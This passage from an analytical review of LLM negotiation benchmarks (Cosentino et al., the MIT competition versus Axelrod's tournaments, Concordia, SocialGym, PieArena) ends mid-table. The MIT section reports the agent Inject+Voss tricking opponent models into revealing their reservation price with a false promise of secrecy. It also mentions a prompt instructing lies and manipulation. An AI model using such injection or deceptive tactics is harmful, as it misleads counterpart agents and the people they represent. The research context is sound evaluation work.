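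Researchers can also change the game by accident when they rewrite a prompt. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested nine models on supply-chain bargaining, with and without a discount for delay. Removing the discount from the prompt removed its formula, the idea of patience and the hint that time mattered. If behaviour changes after such an edit, it is hard to tell which part caused it. Levels of strategic guidance have the same problem if each level adds several pieces of advice.

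### Does a better prompt make a model more cooperative?

The Michigan study's main finding about guidance concerns mistakes, and fixing mistakes can raise a model's cooperation scores without making it more willing to share. Suppose two agents get 0.75 each whenever they reach a deal, but one of them misreads the final offer in a fifth of sessions and rejects it. Their combined welfare averages 1.20. A prompt that fixes the error raises the average to 1.50, even though the terms of their deals haven't changed. It helps to report errors separately, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* does by listing an irrationality rate alongside efficiency and the buyer's share.

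Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. They had two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car, covering the price and nine other terms such as colour, warranty and delivery date. They rescaled each side's utility so that 0 meant walking away and 1 meant its ideal deal. Then they changed the prompts in two ways and ran 100 negotiations for each combination.

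In one experiment, the researchers told the buyer, the seller, both or neither what the other side cared about most. When both knew, the sum of their utilities rose from 1.096 to 1.148, and all of the gain went to the buyer. When only the seller knew, the buyer's utility rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood the information, but they used it to give the other side what it wanted and often failed to ask for anything in return.

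In the other experiment, Cosentino and colleagues required both agents to write a trade plan before each offer, naming something to give up and something to ask for, which is close to what a negotiation teacher would advise. They report utilities only for sessions that ended in a deal. The last column below recalculates those utilities, counting each session without a deal as 0.

| Prompt | Joint utility per deal | Sessions without a deal | Joint utility per session |
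|---|---|---|---|
| No information, no plan | 1.100 | 5% | 1.045 |
| No information, trade plan | 1.081 | 5% | 1.027 |
| Both informed, no plan | 1.165 | 13% | 1.014 |
| Both informed, trade plan | 1.159 | 20% | 0.927 |

Information brought the deals closer to the Pareto frontier, but the trade plan did not. Both informed pairs still did worse per session than the pairs with no information, because they more often failed to agree. The failure rates are uncertain, since agents with no information and no plan failed in 5 percent of sessions here but 13 percent in the first experiment. The rise from 13 to 20 percent could therefore be chance. There is no sign that planning trades made the agents more cooperative.

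The agent's role made a clearer difference. Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to move away from what they thought the seller wanted. When the two preferred different options on terms such as the type of car or the interior, the buyer got its choice 63 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the term. Sellers who conceded on the type of car or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price.

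Both sides were the same model, so a score for Qwen3-235B's cooperativeness would depend on whether it was buying or selling. Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1, but the agents in their main experiments bargained only with copies of themselves. An accommodating seller might do much worse against a buyer built to exploit it.

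## The MIT competition and its model, Axelrod's tournaments

In February 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a tournament for language-model negotiators, with prompts written by people from more than 40 countries. They modelled it on two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Warm agents did better than cold ones, and *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) presents this result as support for Axelrod's finding that being nice is an advantage. Other researchers have since tested how far Axelrod's finding depended on who entered his tournaments, and the same question applies to the MIT result.

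### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod's entrants were programs that played the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two programs choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A program always scores more points in a single round by defecting, but the other program can retaliate in later rounds.

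Fourteen programs entered the first tournament and 63 the second. Each program played every other entrant, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. The highest average score won. Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, came first both times. Axelrod argued that it won because it was nice (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving, not envious, and simple.

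Tit for Tat's success depends on its opponents. Suppose ten programs play each other in matches of 200 rounds, without self-play. If one uses Tit for Tat and nine always defect, Tit for Tat comes last, averaging 0.995 points per round to the defectors' 1.002, because it loses the first round of every match. If two use Tit for Tat and eight always defect, the two come first, averaging 1.218 to the defectors' 1.004, because they get 3 points a round from each other. But if one Tit for Tat and one defector play with eight programs that always cooperate, the defector comes first, averaging 4.56 to Tit for Tat's 2.78.

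Axelrod checked whether a different mix of entrants would have changed the outcome of the second tournament. He found that a program's results against just five of the entrants predicted its overall score almost exactly:

score ≈ 0.795 + 0.202 × S6 + 0.198 × Revised State Transition + 0.110 × Ruler + 0.072 × Tester + 0.086 × Tranquilizer.

Each name stands for the program's average score against that opponent. The equation accounted for 98 percent of the variation in scores. Axelrod then recalculated the results six times. In each of the first five versions, he made a different one of the five opponents count five times as much as before. In the sixth, he did the same for the part of the scores that the equation left unexplained. Tit for Tat won five of these hypothetical tournaments and came second in the other.

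That is good evidence that the win didn't depend on the exact proportions of the programs submitted, but it can't show how Tit for Tat would do against other kinds of program. The entrants in the second tournament knew how the first had gone. The survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that many of their programs would have beaten Tit for Tat in the first tournament. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that many were also designed to resemble Tit for Tat or to cooperate with it. On average, the programs cooperated 75 percent of the time.

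Knight and colleagues got the surviving code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63 percent of the repeats and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent, so Axelrod's tournament could easily have had a different winner. With one to four extra programs from a library of 209, Tit for Tat still won most of the tournaments, between 61 and 85 percent depending on how many programs were added.

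The result changed when all 209 joined at once and the original entrants made up less than a quarter of the pool. Borufsen's program did best among the originals, in 16th place, and Tit for Tat finished below it. Most of the leaders were programs that researchers had trained automatically. These cooperated with each other but seemed to exploit weaker programs. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), which used an earlier version of the library, Tit for Tat won none of 50,000 repeats.

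The tournament's format also affected the results. When each move in the original tournament had a 1 percent chance of flipping by accident, cooperation fell to 65 percent and Tit for Tat dropped out of the top ten. One accidental defection can make two copies of Tit for Tat retaliate against each other for a long time.

Knight and colleagues conclude that Axelrod's tournament was especially favourable to Tit for Tat. His broader advice holds up better, since the strongest programs in the larger tournaments are still mostly nice when there are no accidents, and they return both cooperation and defection. But Knight and colleagues endorse a newer list of principles that advises players to be "a little envious", whereas Axelrod advised against envy.

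### How the MIT competition worked

The MIT competition replaced the two moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma with open conversation. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. The organisers then told participants how their agents had done. Most of the 197 people who submitted a prompt for the final had also entered the preliminary round. The final had three scenarios: the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In both rounds, each pair of agents met twice in every scenario, swapping roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

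Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers chose it because it was cheap and followed prompts closely. They told it to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation, so that the agents' behaviour would come from the participants' prompts. The standard instructions reminded agents that they could walk away.

In the chair scenario, the seller could otherwise sell to a store for $40, and the buyer could get a similar chair there for $120. Value claimed is the difference between the agreed price and the agent's own alternative. If the chair sells for $90, the seller claims $50 and the buyer $30. The two contracts covered several issues. An agent could earn up to 3,500 points from a contract and got 500 if there was no deal. Value created is the sum of the two sides' points, a measure of social welfare.

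The organisers also measured counterpart satisfaction, or "subjective value", with a questionnaire that psychologists had developed for people. The opposing agent rated the outcome, the process, the relationship and the fairness of the negotiation. Finally, the organisers counted the messages needed to reach a deal. NegoMate, the overall winner, analysed its goals and planned its concessions before making offers.

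Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and showing empathy) and dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests). One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts by hand, and these ratings largely matched the model's. An agent called Mr. Nice Guy scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance. The Art of the Deal, whose prompt told it to lie and manipulate to win, scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance.

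### What warmth and dominance were worth

The table converts the paper's estimates into the difference associated with 50 extra points of warmth or dominance. Effects in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Scenario (average result) | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair ($28) | +$3 | (−$1) | +$3 | +$4 |
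| Employment (1,634 points) | +112 | −33 | (+26) | +28 |
| Rental (1,900 points) | +226 | −90 | (−17) | (+10) |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. In the rental scenario, a deal was worth about 2,700 points to each side on average, so an agent that failed to agree scored about 2,200 points less. An agent with 50 extra points of warmth scored 90 points less per deal but 226 more overall, which implies that its agreement rate was about 13 percentage points higher.

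Value created follows the same pattern. An extra 50 points of warmth was associated with about 340 more joint points in the employment scenario and 520 more in the rental scenario, but with no significant change among negotiations that ended in a deal. Nearly every employment deal was worth about 4,300 points in total, give or take 90, so an agent's score for value created in that scenario mostly reflects how often it reached a deal rather than how well it found trade-offs.

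When negotiations ended in a deal, counterpart satisfaction was also nearly the same however warm the agent had been, at about 5.6 out of 7. Warm agents therefore led on individual points, value created and satisfaction largely because they reached agreement more often.

In rental negotiations that ended in a deal, each extra point of warmth meant an agent earned about 1.75 fewer points and its counterpart about 1.68 more, with no significant change in the total. When failed negotiations are included, 50 extra points of warmth were associated with about 228 more points for the agent and 325 more for its counterpart. This is some evidence of cooperation in the everyday sense, since warmer agents on average left more of a deal's value to the other side.

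A warm agent isn't necessarily generous. Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its instructions were to build rapport above all, and then to use what it learned to "get every drop of value". Axelrod classified programs as nice based on their behaviour, whereas the MIT scores describe what an agent's prompt emphasises. The MIT agents also had no memory of earlier negotiations, so they couldn't reward or punish each other over time as Axelrod's programs did.

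Warmth and dominance together account for roughly a quarter of the variation in agents' average points in the two contract scenarios. That is a lot for two ratings of a prompt, but it doesn't show that warmth caused the difference, because participants chose how warm to make their agents and the warmer prompts may have been better in other ways. For example, one of the cold prompts, written for an agent called Loser, reads in full, "Be the worst negotiator possible".

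### When every opponent runs on the same model

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that, in a full round-robin, no agent's success depends on meeting an unusually strong or weak set of opponents. This makes the comparison fair to the 197 finalists. But their opponents were all the same model with different instructions, and may have had habits in common that other negotiators lack.

Two of the published chair negotiations suggest one such habit. The Art of the Deal and Therapist 2.0 were both selling the chair and started at $150. The Art of the Deal insulted the buyer's offers and refused to go below $140, so the buyer left to get a chair from the store for $120. Therapist 2.0 was friendly, lowered its price gradually and sold its chair for $126 with a free cushion. Since the score counts only the price, the second buyer did $6 worse than if it had walked away. A buyer that compared each offer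 with the store's price would have turned down both sellers.

These are only two examples, with different buyers and different final offers. But if GPT-4o-mini tends to accept bad deals from friendly sellers, the competition's results would overstate how well warmth works against more careful opponents.

The agent Inject+Voss exploited a clearer weakness by asking its opponents to list their offers, including their best and final one, and assuring them that it would not see the answer. One buyer revealed that it would pay $120, and Inject+Voss accepted. Inject+Voss came second on value claimed, but its opponents' satisfaction was among the lowest in the competition. A trick that works on GPT-4o-mini can work on nearly every opponent in such a pool, so exploiting one weakness in the model can lift an agent close to the top of the ranking.

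Other models behave differently. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini consistently favoured the buyer, while GPT-4.1-nano favoured the seller. The MIT agents played both roles, which should largely cancel out this bias. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that an attempt to reproduce an earlier negotiation benchmark found that the results depended on which model was used, so it tests its own method on two.

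The advantage of warmth seems to depend on how often negotiations would otherwise fail. In the rental scenario, an agent with 50 extra points of warmth gives up about 90 points per deal, so it earns more overall only if its warmth saves more than about four deals in every hundred negotiations. In this pool it saved about 13. Against opponents that nearly always reach a deal anyway, the warmer agent would have too few failures to prevent and would probably earn less. ANAC agents exchange only offers, so they would respond to a warm agent's concessions but not to its friendliness.

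Jared Curhan, one of the MIT authors, says in Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even if the other treats it badly.

Aggression can also work when opponents are less likely to walk out over it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared people, language models and statistical agents in a trading game with several players. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals that other players often rejected, but they still earned the most. A rejected proposal need not end the bargaining in such a game, whereas a walkout in the MIT competition left both sides without a deal.

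### Which checks would test the claim

Vaccaro and colleagues found that the top agents' rankings stabilized after about 200 negotiations per agent, and each finalist had 392 in every scenario. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rankings, but all of those negotiations were against the same pool of opponents. Their main conclusions also held when they tested whether warmth and dominance had a combined effect beyond their separate ones.

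A third check added the opponent's traits. For agent i against opponent j, the equation was

result = β0 + β1 × warmth(i) + β2 × dominance(i) + β3 × warmth(j) + β4 × dominance(j).

The effects of an agent's own warmth and dominance stayed almost the same. The authors expected this, because in a round-robin every agent meets nearly the same opponents. But the equation assumes that a point of warmth has the same effect, β1, against every opponent. It has no term for the interactions that changed the order of the ANAC agents, so it can't show whether warmth helps against some opponents and not others.

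Adding warmth(i) × warmth(j) and warmth(i) × dominance(j) would test this with data the team already has. The team could also follow Axelrod's method by sorting the 197 opponents into groups by warmth, by dominance and by how often they walk away, then recalculating the effect of warmth with each group in turn counting five times as much. The most informative groups would be the cold, dominant agents and those that rarely walk away. If warmth still helped when these groups were given this extra weight, the claim would hold for a much wider range of GPT-4o-mini opponents.

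The pool changed somewhat between the two rounds, because participants tended to make their agents less warm and more dominant for the final. Dominance had no significant effect on value claimed in the table negotiations but raised it in the chair negotiations. The item and the prices also changed, so the new mix of agents may not explain this difference.

Reweighting cannot add an opponent that runs on a different model. That would require rerunning the same prompts with another model on one side of the negotiation, which would not have been expensive. At the prices the team reports, a full set of rental negotiations cost about $27 with GPT-4o-mini and would have cost about $250 with the larger GPT-4o.

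*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) uses a more varied design, testing nine language models from three families against a fixed set of four other kinds of negotiating program. A warmth experiment could use a similar set, with prompts that differ only in warmth.

Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality engineering with AI agents*, propose part of such an experiment. They accept that the best personality for an agent probably depends on who it is dealing with, and suggest pairing agents at every combination of warmth and dominance. They warn that different models may express the same personality differently, so they call for repeating the experiments on several models.

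People would be another useful group of opponents. An early version of the MIT paper reports 1,550 negotiations between the agents and 259 people, but the team estimated that a reliable ranking would need at least 100 negotiations per agent. In a separate test, a language model read transcripts of people's negotiations and predicted how satisfied they had been. Its ratings correlated fairly well with the people's own (0.58). This supports the satisfaction measure but doesn't show that warm agents reach more deals with people.

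Earlier research on human negotiators is mixed on whether warmth helps. Vaccaro and Curhan cite one study in which a warm tone led to worse economic results in bargaining over a fixed amount, and another in which showing positive emotion made deals more likely.

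## The Concordia Contest: cooperation with partners kept hidden from the designers

Entrants in ANAC and the MIT competition had a fair idea of whom their agents would face, because they could practise against earlier agents or learn from a preliminary round. In the Concordia Contest, held in 2024 as part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, teams submitted their agents without knowing which partners the organisers would test them with. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the results. Tim Baarslag, the first author of the ANAC 2011 analysis, is a co-author.

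The contest was meant to measure "cooperative intelligence". In its announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, the Cooperative AI Foundation defined this as how well an agent can pursue its own goals while also raising social welfare, across many kinds of situations and partners.

### Separating the situation from the partners

The contest took its structure from Melting Pot, a set of tests that researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain built for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, sum it up in one equation:

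substrate + background population = scenario.

The substrate is the situation, including the place, the rules and the things an agent can do there. The background population is the set of other agents in it, which the testers supply. The focal agent is the one being evaluated. Designers can train it in the substrate as much as they like, but it meets the background population only in the test. Image-recognition researchers similarly hold back some pictures for testing.

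An agent can learn to cooperate very well with the partners it trained with but do badly with new ones, and testing it only with familiar partners can hide this weakness. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often coped worse with new partners than agents trained to maximise their own.

They explain the rest of the design with self-driving cars. A manufacturer doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes, or most of the traffic. Melting Pot therefore has two main kinds of scenario. In resident mode, copies of the focal agent outnumber the background agents. In visitor mode, the background agents outnumber the focal ones. (A third mode contains only copies of one agent, to answer the question "what if everyone behaved like that?")

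Concordia used the resident and visitor modes. A resident scenario tests whether copies of an agent keep cooperating with each other when they meet a few outsiders, who may be friendly or may try to exploit the cooperation. A visitor scenario tests whether an agent can work out how everyone around it behaves and fit in.

Partners in a resident scenario are only partly hidden, because most of them are copies of the designer's own agent. Some Concordia teams planned for this. Secret AIgent tried to detect its own copies and cooperate with them, while Sherlock looked for likely colluders and changed its strategy depending on whether it expected any. They finished 20th and 23rd of 26 by Elo rating. Visitor mode is the better test of how an agent treats partners its designer has not seen.

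### Situations with something to gain

The five Concordia substrates are all text-based. A program called the Game Master, named after the referee in a tabletop role-playing game, tells each agent what it can observe. The agent replies in ordinary language, saying what it wants to do, and the Game Master decides what happens. Each agent also gets a character with its own memories and personality, which the designer can't know in advance.

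In one substrate, friends choose which pub to visit, and each has a favourite. In another, workers decide whether to join a strike that will help everyone only if enough of them take part. In a third, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. In a fourth, contestants on a reality show play the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games. In the last, merchants haggle in a fruit market.

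Smith and colleagues call these situations cooperation-eliciting, meaning that a focal agent can do well only by finding and achieving mutual gains. They can therefore use an agent's own results to measure cooperation. In ANAC, an agent could also do well by making its opponents give in, so a high score was poor evidence of cooperativeness.

The rule has to cover the partners as well, since an agent can gain nothing from a partner who will never agree to anything. The organisers based their background agents on common human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness, and cooperating only with those who cooperate. They made most of these populations open to cooperation. In some of the final tests, they used uncooperative partners to see whether agents would notice and protect themselves.

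### Haggling in Fruitville

Haggling is the closest of the five to an ordinary negotiation tournament. Two to four merchants in the town of Fruitville bargain over prices for several rounds, balancing their profit against their relationships with one another. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia*, a copy of the software's release notes, mentions a version in which the merchants choose which item to trade as well as the price.

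In one session, an agent called shuqing_bossy played Maeve Parsnipvale, who was selling bruised apples to Linnea. Maeve claimed to have paid two coins apiece for them and offered them at one and a half. When one coin came up, Maeve said that was a bit low and suggested one and a quarter, and they eventually made a deal. If Maeve really had paid two coins, all of these prices would have meant a loss. In another session, Ivy Mossheart offered Rosalind three coins and seven pence for fruit to resell at home, and they never agreed. The language model that summarised the sessions described both Maeve and Ivy as showing "cooperative intent", so its summaries don't help much in telling good bargaining from bad.

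To see what a haggling score can measure, suppose the seller paid 2 coins for a basket of fruit and the buyer can resell it for 5. Both gain at any price in between. Their combined gain is always 3 coins, and the price only determines how they split it. At a price of 4, the seller gains 2 and the buyer gains 1.

Melting Pot averages the results of all the focal copies and leaves out the background agents. If Concordia's scores work the same way, two copies that trade with each other average 1.5 at any price, so only whether they make a deal affects the score. When a copy sells to a background merchant, every extra coin raises its score, and the merchant's loss doesn't count. Haggling in visitor mode therefore measures individual utility, much as ANAC does. An agent has to reach a deal to score well, but it needn't give its partner more than the minimum the partner will accept.

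Agents have more opportunity to create value in the version with several items. If the merchants could trade either this basket or one with a total gain of only 1 coin, agreeing on this basket would raise their joint gain by 2 coins, while the price would still only divide that gain.

### How the agents scored

The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents for the final evaluation. For about two months beforehand, teams could test an agent once a day on public scenarios and compare their scores on a leaderboard. Many teams studied the leading agents, and a few disguised their own agents' names to make copying harder. The organisers then ran the submitted agents on 14 held-out scenarios, which changed the partners, the time and place of the story, and the number of players.

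Every entrant used the same language model, the nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The teams wrote the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations or ask the model a series of questions before each action. This kept richer teams from buying a better model but, as in the MIT competition, the results may reflect the behavior of one model. Smith and colleagues list this among the contest's limitations and add that the model sometimes produced nothing relevant.

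They put each scenario's results on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised score = (result − lowest possible result) / (highest possible result − lowest possible result).

The average agent scored 0.426, which Smith and colleagues say leaves considerable room for progress. They are probably right, but a score of 1 isn't always the cooperative ideal. In the fruit example, the seller can gain at most 3. If its lowest gain is 0, an even split scores 0.5, and the seller can score 1 only by leaving the buyer with nothing. If the rules also let it sell for 1 coin, at a loss, its lowest result is −1. No deal would then score 0.25, and an even split would score 0.625.

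The average also depends on which 14 scenarios the organisers chose. Agents averaged nearly 0.9 in one and above 0.5 in several others, but did relatively badly in most. The standard error of 0.005 reflects the variation in the scores the organisers collected and does not measure how much the average would change with different scenarios and partners.

Comparing the agents with a baseline avoids some of these problems, because the baseline went through the same tests. Smith and colleagues used their own simple agent, rational_agent, and found that only five entrants did significantly better. The Cooperative AI Foundation's results page, *Concordia Contest*, lists 15 submissions ahead of the best baseline. The two figures are compatible, because 15 entrants have a higher Elo rating than rational_agent but most of those leads are too small to rule out luck.

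Before the contest, the organisers also labelled each situation with the skills they thought it would require. Labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered an agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. In a separate analysis, skill at persuasion was the main difference between the top agents and the baseline.

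Smith and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the contest tests the intended skills. The evidence for individual skills is weaker than it looks, because there were only five substrates. Persuasion is listed as a skill for every substrate except haggling. If the held-out scenarios kept those labels, the estimated effect of persuasion mostly reflects the difference between haggling and the other four substrates, and haggling could be easier for many reasons unrelated to persuasion.

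### The final

Smith and colleagues report five finalists in some places and six in others. Their results list six agents: the five entrants with the highest Elo ratings, plus rational_agent. In the first stage, all the entrants faced partners that the organisers wrote. In the final, the leading agents also faced each other.

That makes the final a rough test of what happens when the partners change. The organisers calculated the Elo ratings separately for each stage, so the table gives each finalist's lead over rational_agent. On the usual chess scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time.

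| Finalist | Elo lead, first stage | Elo lead, final | Place in final by Elo | Place in final by voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | +87 | +102 | 1 | 1 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | +100 | +79 | 2 | 2 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | +85 | +74 | 3 | 3 |
| super_agent | +89 | +17 | 4 | 5 |
| Megamind | +111 | −26 | 6 | 4 |

Megamind led the first stage and ranked ahead of all 25 other agents, including the baseline, in head-to-head comparisons of the results. It finished last by Elo in the final. The winner, taehun_cgcal, had placed fourth in the first stage.

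The two agents' designs may explain this. Megamind chooses, from several "expert" personalities, the one best suited to counter its opponents. The winning agent looks for common ground with the others while considering its own expected profit. Countering opponents might work well against the organisers' fairly simple characters but fail against other strong entrants.

But this is a guess, and the change may be partly luck. Only 26 points separated the five entrants in the first stage, the ratings have no margins of error, and Smith and colleagues warn that Elo can be unstable when agents are close. The voting rules also place Megamind fourth in the final, ahead of the baseline. Still, Megamind's Elo rating went from 111 points above the baseline to 26 below it, a far bigger change than any gap between the five entrants in the first stage.

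Smith and colleagues emphasise that the top three in the final stayed in the same order under Elo and three voting rules. This is weaker support than it sounds. One of the rules, Copeland's method, counts how many of the others each agent beats head to head, and the six finalists scored 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each agent therefore beat everyone below it, which guarantees the same order under all three voting rules. Only Elo could have produced a different order, and it did for the bottom three places.

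The choice of ranking rule mattered much more in the first stage. The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, came second by Copeland's method, eighth by Ranked Pairs and 13th by an experimental method that treats every run as a separate election. If the organisers had used either of the last two to pick five finalists, it would not have reached the final. The ranking rule also determined which agents the finalists would have as partners.

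### Hidden partners are still chosen partners

Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the designers may have overfitted these agents, tuning them too closely to the public scenarios. If so, a ranking based on the public scenarios would have overstated these agents' ability, and the held-out tests prevented that.

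The drop may have other causes. The held-out scenarios included some uncooperative partners, so they may have been harder. In a survey after the contest, participants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through. Because the situations and the partners changed together, the results can't show which of them caused the drop.

Based on Melting Pot's equation, the organisers could test this by running the same agents in the public situations with the held-out partners, and in the held-out situations with the public partners. If scores fell mainly with the held-out partners, the agents had probably learned habits that worked only with the partners they knew.

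Hiding the partners stops designers from building an agent around them, but someone still has to choose those partners. A pool with more stubborn characters and fewer altruists might have produced a different winner, as happened when Renting changed the groups of ANAC agents.

New ranking rules can't show whether an agent has general skill either, because they all start from the same sessions. A better check would be to leave out one type of background agent at a time and rank the entrants again. The organisers could do this for the first stage without running new sessions. If an agent stayed near the top whichever type was left out, that would be stronger evidence of general skill, at least with partners somewhat like the ones the organisers wrote.

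The Melting Pot contest of 2023, Concordia's direct predecessor, had already shown that agents can do well with hidden partners without being cooperative. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 held-out scenarios. The winning entry used hand-written rules for each of the four substrates and could tell its own copies from the background agents. Many high-scoring entries left the background agents with poor results. In one recorded episode, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared its territory. The partners were also only partly hidden, because teams had received scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios for ten days and could adjust their agents in response.

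*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates each entry's cooperative abilities from the contest's results. The top entries tended to do better than others in scenarios that required none of these abilities, while some lower-ranked entries were better at cooperating. The average score did not show this difference because it counted success in both kinds of scenario equally.

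Concordia's requirement of mutual gains makes that sort of victory harder, since an agent that drives its partners away has nobody left to make a deal with. But an agent can still make the deal and keep most of the gains. Trivedi and colleagues recommended that future contests also measure how the background agents fare. The Concordia software calculates scores for the focal agent's partners, but the rankings use only the focal agents' own scores. Ranking the same agents by how well their partners did would show whether taehun_cgcal's search for common ground also benefited its partners.

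## SocialGym and PieArena: do language-model rankings hold when the opponents change?

He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SOCIALGYM*, ran a tournament among ten language models and found that each model's rating hardly depended on the opponents it met. This is the best evidence so far that language models are less sensitive to their opponents than the ANAC agents were, although only a small part of the tournament was negotiation.

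### Ten models and 22 games

SocialGym is a collection of 22 games whose rules decide who won, so nobody has to judge the players' conversations. He and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and seven smaller models from the Gemma and Qwen families. The models played 4,588 games, and no model played against itself. Eighteen of the 22 games, all competitive, count towards the Elo ratings, and each model's rating is based on about 3,700 comparisons with other players' scores.

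To check the effect of opponents, the researchers sorted each model's opponents into stronger, similar and weaker groups, with cutoffs 30 Elo points above and below the model's own rating. A model rated 30 points above its opponent should win about 54 percent of the time. Some models had no opponents in one or two of the groups, which left 25 pairs of a model and an opponent group. In 21 of the 25, the model's actual win rate was within 2 percentage points of the Elo prediction.

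He and colleagues also recalculated each model's rating against only the top three, the middle four or the bottom three models. The ratings moved by 8 points on average, or about one percentage point of win rate. The ten models' ratings span 200 points, so shifts of this size could swap models with similar ratings but would not otherwise change the ranking.

Some of this agreement comes from the method itself, which picks ratings that make each model's total of predicted wins almost equal to its actual total. All of GPT-5-mini's opponents fell into the weaker group, so its predicted and actual win rates, both 68 percent, could hardly have differed. Grouping opponents also lets better-than-predicted results against some offset worse-than-predicted results against others. The two largest prediction errors, about 4 percentage points each, were in groups with only one opponent, though errors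 of that size could be due to chance.

The groups separate opponents by strength, but the ANAC rankings changed mostly because of opponents' bargaining styles. A check like this would have put the conceder AgentFish and the hardliner SmartAgent in the same weaker group for most of the 2022 entrants and averaged their results, even though they affect an opponent's score in opposite ways.

### Rankings by type of game

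The overall rating also combines very different games. The table shows how closely the ranking in each family of games matches the overall ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Family | Games in the rating | Share of episodes | Rank correlation with overall order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden roles (such as Werewolves) | 6 | 43% | 0.96 |
| Social strategy (such as Survivor) | 2 | 6% | 0.85 |
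| Simple matrix games (such as the Prisoner's Dilemma) | 4 | 24% | 0.55 |
| Bluffing (such as Liar's Dice) | 4 | 16% | 0.47 |
| Economic (Bargaining and the card-trading game Bohnanza) | 2 | 11% | 0.04 |

The overall order is close to a ranking of how well the models find or hide werewolves. In the two economic games, which are the closest to negotiation, GPT-5-mini came first and Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model and last overall, came second. The nine models below first place were too close to separate statistically, so their order is not reliable.

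He et al. ran the opponent check on all 18 games combined. A model that counts as a strong opponent overall may be a weak one in Bargaining, so the check can't show whether bargaining results depend on the opponent. Repeating the check on the economic games alone would be more relevant, but each model played only about 54 episodes of each game, or six per opponent in Bargaining.

### PieArena: business-school cases

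*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on cases adapted from MBA negotiation courses. The two sides exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds, and each knows only its own preferences and fallback. The "pie" is the value a deal creates beyond what the two sides would have without it, and an agent's pie share is its fraction of that value.

The models negotiated with each other in three cases. *Hire Talent* covers the terms of a job offer, such as salary, start date and location, and *Service Quote* covers a contractor's price. In *IP License*, an inventor and a firm agree on an upfront payment and a bonus that the firm pays only if regulators approve the invention. The inventor is more optimistic about approval than the firm, so both can gain from using the bonus. If the inventor puts the chance at 60 percent and the firm at 20 percent (made-up figures),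 a $100 bonus is worth $60 to the inventor and costs the firm $20 in expectation. Replacing $40 of the upfront payment with that bonus makes each side $20 better off by its own estimate.

Each model faced each of the other 12 six times in each role and case. The ranking model then gives each language model a single skill number and predicts its pie share as

expected share of A = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = skill(A) − skill(B) + adjustments for role and speaking order.

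This rating is like Elo, except that it predicts an agent's share of the pie instead of whether it wins. GPT-5 led with a skill of 0.222 and ERNIE 4.5 came last with −0.357. Without the adjustments, that difference of 0.579 means GPT-5 should get about 64 percent of the pie against ERNIE 4.5. Seven of the models ranked between these two had nearly identical ratings.

Zhu and colleagues also had each model negotiate 20 times with a copy of itself, which they call mirror-play. They used another job-offer case, SnyderMed, and measured how much of the largest possible pie the two copies created. The table compares these results with cross-play results for seven of the 13 models, run with their ordinary prompts.

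| Model | Pie created with a copy of itself (rank) | Rank on share: job offer | Rank on share: licence | Rank on share: price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% (1) | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% (2) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84.2% (7) | 6 | 1 | 2 |
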